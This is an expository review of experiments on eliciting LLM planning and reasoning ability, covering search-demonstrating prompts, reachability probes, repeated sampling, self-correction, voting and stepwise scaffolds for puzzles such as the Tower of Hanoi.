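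Self-consistency gave mixed results on the tower-stacking problems. Stechly and colleagues drew five samples per problem and took the most common plan. With the stacking prompt, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy fell from 40.6% to 24.5%, while Claude's rose slightly, from 24.5% to 26.4%. They did not test GPT-4 this way. For most problems, all five plans were different, so the system had to pick one at random, which was no better than drawing a single sample. Voting works best when answers are short and correct samples agree, but a plan with dozens of actions can go wrong in many ways, so a majority is unlikely.

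These results come from 2024 models. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro could produce the shortest possible plan for Blocksworld problems with over 100 goal blocks.

### Prompts that demonstrate search

Even the old models could do far better than the first experiments suggested. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (Sel, Jia and Jin, 2025) uses a prompt whose examples show a search, including wrong turns and returns to earlier states, instead of a straight path to the answer. The examples also restate the positions of the blocks at intervals, so the model does not have to work them out from a long list of moves. The model does the whole search in one response, with no outside program to check its plan.

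| Model | Chain of thought | Search examples | Search examples with restated positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35% | 45% | 82% |
| Claude | 43% | 66% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 25% | 35% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 4% | 3% | 5% |

Sel and colleagues cite a human score of 78% on Blocksworld, so the two best models did slightly better than people. On Logistics, a PlanBench domain about moving packages by truck and plane, the full prompt raised GPT-4's score from 14% to 80%.

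The companion study's prompt restated the positions at every action, but that alone gained GPT-4 almost nothing. Examples of search alone added 10 points for GPT-4, and the two together added 47. With the full prompt, GPT-4 wrote about 313 tokens per Blocksworld problem, compared with 67 for ordinary chain of thought, which is barely enough to list the actions.

GPT-4's score on Blocksworld hardly changed under several reasonable prompts, yet its elicitation gap was at least 47 points. This is the clearest evidence against treating the early null results as limits of the models. The early testers varied the wording and annotations of their prompts, but every prompt had the model follow a single line of reasoning.

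Sel and colleagues used problems like those in PlanBench, which had three to five blocks, so their scores do not show whether the gain would hold for much taller towers. The smallest Llama model gained almost nothing, so the prompt may only help models that can already apply single actions fairly reliably.

### Two planning abilities

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent null result on particular parts of planning. It uses *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues), a benchmark that breaks planning into eight kinds of question. The tasks include listing the actions that are possible now, working out how an action changes the state, and deciding whether a fact can ever become true. Another task is to name a *landmark*, a fact that must hold at some point in every successful plan. In the three-block example, one landmark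 is that A has nothing on top of it. Models must write their own answers rather than choose from a list, and a program checks them. All but a few of the models tested in the *ACPBench Hard* paper scored below 65%, so most had plenty of room to improve.

Huang and colleagues gave 1,040 of these questions, 130 of each kind, to models from three open families: Qwen, Gemma and Granite. The largest had 27 billion parameters. They compared three conditions:

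- In the direct condition, the model saw solved examples without reasoning and had its thinking mode switched off.
- In the chain-of-thought condition, the examples included reasoning and the thinking mode was on. Any gain therefore combines the effect of the prompt with that of reasoning the model learned in training.
- In the scratchpad condition, the model worked inside a coding-agent scaffold and kept files of states to explore, states already visited, dead ends and candidate answers. It could read and write files but not run programs.

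They then fitted statistical models from educational testing, which infer hidden abilities from patterns of right and wrong answers. In the version they preferred, a correct answer requires two abilities at once:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\theta_1 - b_1)\,\sigma(\theta_2 - b_2), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are a model's abilities under one of the conditions, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are how much of each ability the question requires. Because the formula multiplies two probabilities, strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other. If the two factors are 90% and 10%, the model answers correctly 9% of the time. Raising the first factor to 99% increases accuracy to only 9.9%, while raising the second to 50% increases it to 45%.

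The first ability mattered most for questions about single actions and their effects, and for finding errors in a given plan. The second mattered most for landmarks and questions about what is reachable. The two-ability model predicted 86.1% of held-out answers correctly, a modest improvement over 84.7% for a one-ability model. It also scored better on a standard measure that penalizes extra complexity. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark's own division into tasks may have contributed to the split.

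Larger models and more reasoning improved only the first ability. Chain of thought raised $\theta_1$ by 1.81 on average, enough to lift its factor from 50% to 86%, but lowered $\theta_2$ by 0.39. The scratchpad raised $\theta_1$ by 1.97 and lowered $\theta_2$ by 1.19. For seven of the eight models on which the agent worked properly, the scratchpad was no more accurate overall than chain of thought. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 scored 47.8% with direct answers, 62.0% with chain of thought and 53.6% with the scratchpad. A prompt that specifically asked for reasoning about landmarks and reachability helped most of the Qwen models on those tasks but hurt all three Gemma models.

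### How firm the reachability limit is

The flat result is partly a floor effect. On the quarter of questions that demanded the most of the second ability, Qwen3.5 27B scored 1% with the scratchpad. On the worst task, naming an action that can never become possible, scores were 7% to 8% with chain of thought. In one delivery problem, the right answer was unloading a plane at a place with no airport, but the model named a flight that was already possible.

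Other results suggest that the second ability can improve. Huang and colleagues also tried a memory loop, in which the model analyzes its failures and tries again. They describe the benefit as concentrated in questions about single actions, but the scores for Qwen3.5 27B do not fit that description. Its score rose by 11.6 points on landmarks, from 53.8% to 65.4%, and by 6.2 on fact reachability, compared with 3 to 8 points on the three single-action and plan-checking tasks. Gemma 4 12B also gained 8.5 points on landmarks. With 130 questions per task, each of these differences is uncertain, but in their own statistical analysis the loop raised both abilities in both models. Only the task about impossible actions stayed below 10%.

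The form of the question mattered even more. With chain-of-thought prompts, models correctly named an impossible action about 3% of the time on average, but picked one from four options 69% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Huang and colleagues regard the multiple-choice score as inflated because the model doesn't have to search for the answer, but the score does suggest that the models could often recognize an answer they could not find.

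To find out what the model lacked, Huang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5 27B a complete, computer-generated list of reachable facts. Its score on fact reachability rose from 55.4% to 70.0%. Irrelevant text of the same length did not produce this gain, and a partial list lowered the score to 36.9%. When the model had to write its own program to generate the list, it scored only 35.4%, mainly because it translated the problem into code incorrectly. A scaffold that includes a reliable planning program could therefore raise the fact reachability score without retraining. The complete list helped little on the other two tasks. The score on landmarks did not improve, and the score on impossible actions rose only from 6.9% to 10.0%.

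### Information in the hidden states

A model can contain information that does not reach its answers. To look for it, Huang and colleagues trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads the numbers a model's layers compute while processing text (its hidden states). The probe predicted whether a proposed answer was valid, and the model judged the same answer in words. Averaged over the Qwen3.5 models, the probe was right 66% of the time, while the models were right 50% of the time.

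The 16-point difference suggests that the models held information that prompting did not bring out. In 32% of cases the probe was right and the model was wrong, which Huang and colleagues call "externalization failures". This figure adds little to the two average accuracies, because a probe that is right 66% of the time and a model that is right 50% of the time would produce about 33% such cases even if their answers were unrelated.

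The probe scored highest, at 88%, on working out the effect of an action, a task on which reasoning already improves performance. It scored 71% on fact reachability and about 58% on landmarks and impossible actions. Huang and colleagues infer that the models largely lack the second ability, and that better elicitation is unlikely to close the gap. The low probe scores support this inference, although a linear probe can miss information that a model stores nonlinearly.

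A probe also learns from labeled answers, unlike a prompt, so a better prompt might not match its accuracy. Huang and colleagues directly tested whether the list of reachable facts helped the model more on questions that only the probe had answered correctly than on questions that both had answered incorrectly. With the list, the model correctly answered 12.2% of the first group and 14.3% of the second, a difference well within chance. The probe did not identify the questions on which this kind of help would work.

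### Reachability in larger models

Huang and colleagues note that larger models may behave differently, and a separate benchmark supports this. *PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) tested models on Petri nets, diagrams in which each move removes tokens from some places and adds them to others. Some questions ask how many states can be reached within a given number of moves, or whether a particular move can ever happen. Guessing scores about 25% overall.

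On the hardest set, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 31.3% at medium reasoning effort and 77.8% at the highest setting. Claude Opus 5 rose from 58.1% at medium effort to 71.8% at high effort, and then stopped improving. Gemma 4 31B, which is close in size to the largest models Huang and colleagues tested, rose only from 23.8% to 25.8%, no better than guessing. On the easy set, the same increase in effort raised its score from 27.9% to 38.4%.

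These scores average over several kinds of question, including a search for the shortest route to a target, so they do not isolate reachability. Still, they make it unlikely that extra reasoning is useless for such questions. The small models' flat results look more like a floor effect, since a stronger model can improve with the same method. A null result from a 27-billion-parameter model is therefore weak evidence about the elicitation gap of a frontier model on the same task.

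## Experiments with repeated sampling and self-checking

A system that draws many answers, or revises its own, may never produce a correct one, or it may produce one and not select it as its final answer. Testers with the answer key can tell these failures apart. They count the problems for which at least one sample is correct, then count the problems the system gets right when it has to choose an answer itself. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) calls the difference between the two counts the *generation-verification gap*. The best-known experiments on this gap date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that developers have long since replaced, but their designs are still useful.

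### Ten thousand samples per problem

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured *coverage*, the share of problems that at least one sample solves. They drew 10,000 answers to each of 128 mathematics problems from a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. Coverage was 82.9% with 100 samples and 98.44%, or all but two problems, with 10,000.

They also tried three ways of choosing an answer without the answer key: a majority vote, the top score from a *reward model* (a separate model trained to rate answers), and a vote weighted by those scores. Over the same range, the accuracy of the method that improved most rose from 40.50% to 41.41%, which is 53 problems correct. On 73 other problems, the model had written a correct answer but the method selected a wrong one.

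Coverage can overstate ability when answers are short, because a model may guess correctly at least once in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues graded the reasoning behind 105 correct answers to easier problems and found it valid in over 90% of cases, so luck explains little there. But they graded only the Llama model. A far weaker model, Pythia with 160 million parameters, went from 0.27% on one attempt to 57% coverage on the harder problems, and some of that may be guessing. Programs are much harder to guess, and no Pythia model of any size solved any of a set of competition programming problems in 10,000 attempts per problem.

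When an automatic check can identify correct answers, a model's score equals its coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system of the time fixed 43%. However, the same tests were used to select the fixes and to grade them, and a programmer facing a new bug rarely has such a complete set. Some people who misuse a model do have a good check, since an attacker can see whether an exploit works. For such tasks, coverage is a better estimate of the danger than the score from a single attempt.

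### Wrong programs that pass the tests

In the paper first known as *Inference Scaling fLaws*, Stroebl and colleagues used a small original set of tests to choose programs for short programming tasks and a much larger hidden set to grade them. The system submitted the first program that passed the small set. One incorrect program that passed was supposed to keep only the positive numbers in a list, but it also converted decimals to whole numbers. The small set missed this error because it contained no decimals.

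Besides the ceiling on accuracy that follows from such errors, they measured how many attempts are worth making if a wrong program does harm. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong one that passed the small set lost $c$ points, and finding no passing program earned nothing. If $s$ is the share of passing programs that are correct, submitting one pays off on average only when

$$s > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

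At $c = 4$, four in five passing programs must be correct to break even. The best number of attempts was then five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models tested, even ignoring the computation used. The models solve the easy tasks within a few attempts, and programs that pass on the remaining hard tasks are more likely to be wrong.

The low optimal number of attempts depends on the penalty for wrong answers. Most benchmarks penalize a wrong answer no more than a blank, so scores level off with extra attempts but don't fall. The optimum also varied widely between models when the penalty was low, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why.

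### Models that revise their own answers

A model might do better than a vote if it could find its own mistakes. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review the answer and answer again, for up to two rounds. In a second condition, they used the answer key to stop the process as soon as the answer was right.

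| Model and task | First answer | After two rounds | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

Earlier papers had reported gains from the version with the answer key, but most of the gain on common-sense questions requires no self-correction. Each question has five options, so a program that was told when its answer was wrong and guessed among the untried options would fix half its errors in two rounds, on average. That would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%.

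Without the key, GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. The wording of the review prompt may be part of the reason, because an instruction to find problems with an answer implies that there are some. Huang and colleagues tried three prompts with more neutral wording on GPT-4-Turbo. After two rounds, its score on the mathematics questions went from 91.5% to between 90% and 91%. That is a drop of only one to three questions out of 200, so for this model the results are better evidence of no gain than of harm. With the same prompts, however, Llama 2 fell from 62% to between 30.5% and 41.5%.

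Huang and colleagues made two other comparisons that help in judging self-correction results. Three copies of GPT-3.5 debating the mathematics questions reached 83.0% after nine responses, but a plain vote over nine responses reached 88.2%. In a task that required writing text with a given list of words, an earlier paper had reported that self-correction raised the share of words included from 44% to 67%. Huang and colleagues added an instruction to use all the words to the first prompt and got 81.8% before any self-correction, which then lowered the share to 75.1%. Some of the apparent gain from self-correction can therefore be an elicitation gap that a better first prompt would close.

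### Self-critique compared with a sound checker

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, ran a longer loop with GPT-4 on tasks where a conventional program can check every answer exactly. The tasks were the Game of 24, Blocksworld, an obfuscated version of Blocksworld, and graph coloring, which requires coloring the points of a network so that no two linked points share a color. The critic was either GPT-4 itself or a *sound* checker, a program that never accepts a wrong answer. The loop ran for up to 15 rounds per problem, with 100 problems per task.

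| Task | One attempt | Self-critique | Sound checker reporting the first error | Sound checker, 25 fresh samples | Vote among 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 42% | 6% |
| Graph coloring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 44% | 14% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 72% | 42% |
| Obfuscated Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 14% | 4% |

Self-critique lowered the score in three of the four tasks, mostly because GPT-4 rejected correct answers. In a separate test, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colorings and 100 of 103 correct plans in the obfuscated domain. Each rejection triggers another attempt, and when the rounds run out the system submits its last answer, which is often worse than the first. Some of the drop therefore comes from the rule of submitting the last answer. A system that submitted its first answer when none passed would probably have stayed near its starting score.

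This problem was hard to see from GPT-4's overall accuracy as a judge. GPT-4 judged 72.4% of the colorings correctly, but most of the colorings were invalid, so rejecting every one would have scored 76.4%. On ordinary Blocksworld, it rejected only 15% of correct plans, and self-critique raised the score by 15 points.

Stechly and colleagues concluded that the content of the feedback hardly matters, and that most of the benefit comes from many guesses and a sound checker. Three of their tasks support this, but Blocksworld does not. GPT-4 reached 60% there when the checker reported only that a plan was wrong, and 87% when the checker identified the first error.

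*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) recommends a design called LLM-Modulo. The model proposes a solution, external checkers test it, and the errors they find go into the next prompt. The loop ends when a solution passes every checker or the budget runs out. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024) reports that this loop notably improved the performance of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on scheduling problems. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) found that it also helped o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

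A sound checker ensures that any plan it accepts is correct, but the model still has to find a correct plan. In the obfuscated domain, GPT-4 left 86% of problems unsolved even with 25 samples and a perfect checker, so its main failure there was in producing correct plans. In graph coloring, it solved 44% of problems with the same setup but 2% with self-critique, so much of the failure came from not recognizing which answers were correct.

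### A more exacting review prompt

Google DeepMind researchers later got far larger gains from self-critique on the same kind of planning problem. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) used non-reasoning models from 2024. Their review prompt included the domain's rules and told the model to go through the plan one action at a time, check each precondition, and write out the resulting state. If the model judged the plan wrong, it tried again with its earlier attempts and critiques in context, up to ten times.

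Self-checking raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks from 49.8% to 85.5%, and to 89.3% when five critiques voted on each plan. With a perfect checker in the same loop, it scored 91.5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 68.0% to 89.5%.

The wording of the review prompt made most of the difference. On somewhat larger problems, Bohnet and colleagues removed one element of the prompt after another:

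| Review prompt | Before critique | After ten revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 55.7% | 79.5% |
| Without the rules of the domain | 56.0% | 74.4% |
| Also without the procedure for checking each action | 55.2% | 64.0% |
| Only a request to verify the plan by chain of thought | 56.1% | 57.5% |

A tester who had used only the last prompt would have wrongly concluded that self-critique adds about a point. The early planning prompts could lead to the same kind of mistake. Model size also mattered, since the self-critique loop did not help the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on Blocksworld.

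On obfuscated Blocksworld, self-critique with voting raised Gemini's score from 22.3% to 37.8%, about the same as the 37.3% it reached with a perfect checker. Better checking could not have raised the score further, because the model wasn't producing correct plans for the remaining problems.

Plans suit this method because they can be checked against explicit rules. Facts often have no such rules, and *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites an earlier measurement in which the Qwen-2 models had no generation-verification gap on a set of factual questions.

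### Reasoning models that check without being asked

Reasoning models do much of their checking inside the chain of thought, so a separate review may repeat it. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 open models on nine benchmarks and calculated how much accuracy would rise if a system kept resampling until a given checker accepted an answer. For the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models, the calculated gain was almost zero when they checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from a different model family.

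Lu and colleagues suggest that self-checking adds little because these models already check their work as they answer. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in 1% to 2% of answers from two older families. Another likely cause is the similarity between the model that solves the problem and the model that checks the answer. The better a model was at solving problems, the more often it accepted its own wrong answers. A tester can therefore gain more by having a model from a different family check the answers than by having the same model check them again.

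Self-checking phrases in a model's output don't show that the check accomplished anything. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, located every candidate answer in the chains of thought of eight reasoning models on mathematics problems. After a model's first answer, over 90% of its reflections left that answer unchanged, and mostly fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. The text after the first answer took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found even less benefit in DeepSeek-R1, where checks after the answer corrected only five answers, all of which had failed because of formatting errors.

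Kang and colleagues' results suggest that telling a reasoning model to recheck its finished answer will usually change little. They don't show that such models are bad at catching mistakes, because the study counted only what came after the first complete answer and left out mistakes the model noticed while working toward it. Confirming an answer is also the right outcome when the answer is correct.

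*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even small models judged solutions, including those by other models, much more accurately after being trained to do so.

### What voting still adds

Voting over repeated samples was once among the most effective methods. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) cites figures showing that it raised accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 56.5% with one chain of thought to 74.4% with 40. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) found that with recent models the gains level off early and sometimes reverse at high sample counts.

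*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared eight open models, including two Qwen3 models tested with their reasoning mode on and off. On one mathematics benchmark, a vote among eight samples added 1.1 points for reasoning models and 3.5 for the others. The difference was a ceiling effect. The reasoning models started at about 95%, so they had fewer errors to fix, and voting removed a quarter of the errors in both groups. On four other benchmarks, where there was more room to improve, voting removed 16% of the errors for reasoning models and 9% for the others.

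These averages reflect two opposing changes. With reasoning on, wrong answers matched each other more often, which makes a wrong majority more likely. For the larger Qwen3 model on the first benchmark, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem matched rose from 30% to 49%. But the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were correct fell from 37% to 14% across the benchmarks, so the vote could go wrong on fewer problems.

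Althoubi also tried weighting each vote by signs of confidence, such as the probability the model assigned to its answer or the length of its reasoning. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark beat a plain majority vote by a statistically significant margin. The weighted and plain votes almost always picked the same answer. All eight models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters and drew only eight samples per problem, so the results could differ with larger models or more samples.

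## Experiments on multi-step composition puzzles

To solve a planning problem, a model has to find a plan and then write it out without a mistake. Arithmetic and some classic puzzles have well-known procedures that always work, so testers can put the procedure in the prompt and see whether the model still fails. If it does, it has trouble carrying out the steps, and explaining them further is unlikely to help.

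### Multiplication as a computation graph

*Compositional reasoning* means combining several simple steps into one answer, with later steps using the results of earlier ones. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) described such tasks as *computation graphs*, in which each node is a value and arrows connect it to the values computed from it. The graph for 7 × 49 has these layers:

1. Multiply 7 by 9 to get 63, and 7 by 4 to get 28.
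2. Split 63 into a final digit, 3, and a carry, 6.
3. Add the carry to 28 to get 34.
4. Join 34 and 3 to get 343.

The graph's depth is the length of its longest chain of dependent steps, which is four here. Multiplying 27 by 49 requires a second multiplication, 20 by 49, which gives 980, and then adding the two results to get 1,323. Extra digits make the graph deeper and also wider, and the added width means the model has to keep track of more intermediate values at once.

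Dziri and colleagues tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, logic-grid puzzles and a number-picking problem. In the logic-grid puzzles, clues determine who lives in each of several houses, what pet they own and so on. The number-picking problem is to choose numbers from a list so that their sum is as high as possible and no two are next to each other in the list. If the list is 3, 5, 4, the best choice is 3 and 4. *Dynamic programming* solves this efficiently by going through the list once and keeping the best totals so far.

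On all three tasks, accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero as the problems grew. GPT-4 answered 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications correctly when asked directly. Adding solved examples to the prompt did not change the trend. Accuracy rose when the examples included a *scratchpad*, which is a worked solution that shows the whole graph, but the gain disappeared on larger problems.

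Dziri and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications, 142,000 list problems and 41,000 logic puzzles. The model solved almost all problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, with or without scratchpads in the training data. Two much longer training runs on multiplication, which together cost $90,000, did not help with larger problems either.

### Matching familiar pieces

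Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models matched familiar pieces of the graph instead of learning the general procedure. The calculations a problem required had appeared more often in the training data when the model answered correctly than when it answered wrongly. On four-digit by two-digit multiplications, a size absent from the training data, the model made at least one error in its working for 82.3% of the problems it answered correctly. The models also learned shortcuts. For example, a model can get the last digit of a product right without doing the rest of the multiplication, because that digit depends only on the last digits of the two factors.

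The correct answers with faulty working are good evidence that the model did not always use the procedure it wrote down. The link with training frequency is weaker evidence, because a model that had learned the procedure imperfectly would also do best on the calculations that appeared most often in its training data. Many wrong results in the scratchpads came from correct calculations on a wrong number from an earlier step, as would happen if errors compounded.

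*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) repeated the list problem with detailed pseudocode in the prompt. Accuracy still fell along the predicted curve as the lists grew longer. The models could easily describe the algorithm, so their errors came from executing it.

### The collapse on larger puzzles

Researchers at Apple tested whether reasoning models had overcome this limit. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) used a version of Blocksworld and three other puzzles:

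- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a stopover. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one. With $n$ disks this takes at least $2^n-1$ moves, so 5 disks take 31 moves, 8 take 255 and 10 take 1,023.
- In Checker Jumping, $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers in a row swap sides by sliding into a single gap or jumping over one checker of the other color. This takes at least $(n+1)^2-1$ moves.
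- In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

The models had up to 64,000 tokens and no tools, and made 25 attempts at each puzzle size. A program checked every move, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong. The main comparisons were Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking mode on versus off, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 versus its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3.

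Shojaee and colleagues found that the benefit of reasoning depended on puzzle size. On small puzzles, the non-reasoning versions of the models matched or beat the reasoning versions with fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning versions had a clear advantage. On large puzzles, both scored close to zero, and drawing more samples did not help at any budget tested. Near the size where their accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models started writing shorter chains of thought, although they mostly had plenty of tokens left.

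Shojaee and colleagues supplied an algorithm in the prompt for two puzzles, and it did not change the point at which accuracy collapsed in either one. The Tower of Hanoi result is more informative because the algorithm determines every move. For Checker Jumping, the pseudocode only tells the model to try each legal move and backtrack from dead ends, so the model still had to search for a solution.

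Errors compounding at a constant rate cannot fully explain the collapse, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet made errors much more often per move with 8 disks than with 5. It was nearly perfect with 5 disks. If it solved 24 of 25 attempts at that size, the same error rate per move would give it about a 71% chance of solving the puzzle with 8 disks. Its actual accuracy was near zero, and it typically made its first wrong move around move 40 or 50.

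### Impossible puzzles and output limits

The paper drew many objections within weeks. A forum post, *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, calls it a classic blunder to pass over mundane explanations of a test result in favor of a grander hypothesis. Lawsen (2025) proposed several such explanations in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus.

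One objection was that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three people, yet the original test counted these cases as failures. This was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues removed the cases from their revised paper. They added that most models already failed with three pairs, which need only 11 crossings.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025), an independent re-run, shows that this early failure did not extend to every reasoning model of the time. The re-run gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable puzzles. Gemini had little trouble with two-person boats, the kind Apple had used for three pairs, and it reliably took 100 pairs across in a four-person boat. That takes nearly 200 crossings, but one pair can ferry the others over, one pair at a time. Gemini did worst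 with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where few sequences work, so the number of crossings is a poor measure of this puzzle's difficulty.

Lawsen also argued that the Tower of Hanoi test ran into output limits. An early version of the reply put the limit at 6 or 7 disks, on the mistaken assumption that models write out the full list of moves at every step. The corrected calculation uses 10 tokens per move, so 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 or 13 disks, well beyond the point where accuracy collapsed. Lawsen then argued instead that models cut the list short before they reach the limit, and some outputs do include text about stopping to avoid excessive length.

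Early stopping can explain only part of the collapse. Shojaee and colleagues replied that the first wrong move usually comes long before the end of the solution, and cutting a solution short would not produce a wrong move. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues greatly shortened each answer by asking Gemini for a fixed number of moves at a time and then giving it the resulting position. It still failed consistently from about 8 disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse. They began to struggle at 4 disks and often moved the same disks back and forth without making progress.

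### Answering with a program

Lawsen got a very different result by asking for a short program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks, instead of a list of all 32,767 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three other models were highly accurate, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran only a few trials and called the experiment preliminary.

Shojaee and colleagues object that tools would defeat the test's purpose, because standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data. That is fair if the goal is to measure how well a model carries out steps in text, but an elicitation gap depends on which methods the tester allows. If the model is allowed to run code, the gap on the Tower of Hanoi is close to 100 points at sizes where it otherwise scores zero. When the model had to write out the moves, the prompts in these experiments produced almost no gain.

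### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a scaffold that overcame the collapse without running code to find the moves. Using GPT-4.1 mini, a small non-reasoning model from OpenAI, the scaffold solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, and made no mistakes.

The scaffold, called MAKER, makes separate calls to the model for each move. Each call contains the rules, a procedure for choosing the move, the previous move and the current position. The model returns the next move and the new position, which the scaffold puts into the calls for the next move. For each move, the scaffold samples answers until one has appeared three more times than any other. It discards answers that have the wrong format or exceed 750 tokens. Roughly 10% of answers longer than about 700 tokens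 were wrong, compared with around 0.1% of shorter ones.

Let $p$ be the chance that a single answer is correct, and assume the worst case, in which all wrong answers agree with each other. If the winner needs a lead of $k$ votes, the chance of getting all $s$ moves right is

$$\left(1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}\right)^{-s}.$$

With $p = 0.999$ and no voting, a run of a million moves has practically no chance of success. A lead of two votes raises the chance to about 35%, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so even very long tasks need few extra votes.

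Splitting the task kept $p$ high. When Meyerson and colleagues tested single moves in isolation, the error rate hardly changed as they added disks, whereas errors become more frequent on larger puzzles when the model gives one long answer. Splitting also made voting effective, because correct answers for a single move are identical. The errors were also mostly random. In two runs over the same 10,000 moves, no move went wrong both times. However, one move in the full run needed 18 votes because the model repeatedly gave the same wrong answer.

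### How much the designers supplied

The procedure in MAKER's prompt leaves the model almost nothing to plan. If the last move did not involve the smallest disk, the model moves that disk one peg along in a fixed direction. Otherwise, it makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. The designers also decided how to divide the task and represent the position. Their format check rejects any position with a missing or duplicate disk.

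Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the execution of a strategy, not its discovery. They also report that language models most often suggest this same procedure when they aren't given one, so the model may not have needed people to provide it. But people did decide to repeat the procedure in every call and to ask for one move at a time.

| Tower of Hanoi test | Procedure in the prompt | Moves per call | Voting | Result |
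|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shojaee and colleagues, standard prompt | No | All | No | Collapse at about 8 disks |
| Shojaee and colleagues, with algorithm | Yes | All | No | Collapse at about the same size |
| Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, stepwise | No | A fixed number | No | Failure from about 8 disks |
| Meyerson and colleagues | Yes | One | Yes | 20 disks solved |

The comparison is rough because the tests used different models, but it suggests that the procedure does not help much if the model has to write all the moves in one answer, and that splitting the task does not help much if the model has to work out the procedure again in every call.

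A preliminary experiment on multiplication supplied less knowledge of the task. The model itself proposed how to break each problem into two simpler ones, and the scaffold chose among the proposals and results by vote. With enough votes, GPT-4.1 mini multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers perfectly and reached 95% accuracy on six-digit numbers. Five digits was the largest size tested in *Faith and Fate*, and accuracy at that size was near zero.

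### Moves that voting cannot fix

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) applied the same approach to Checker Jumping and included the best strategy in every prompt. Asking for one move per call generally worked better than asking for the whole solution or restarting the model from its latest position, but GPT-5.2 did better with restarts on larger boards. This is a more controlled test of splitting because the procedure was the same in each condition.

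Voting was less dependable on Checker Jumping than on the Tower of Hanoi. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, had an error rate of at most 8% on any move. On Checker Jumping, the model made almost no errors on most moves but was wrong more than half the time on a few, which voting cannot correct. With one move per call and voting, GPT-5.2 solved every run with 14 checkers per side, none with 15 and 96% with 16. The solutions take 224, 255 and 288 moves, respectively, so length alone cannot explain the failures.

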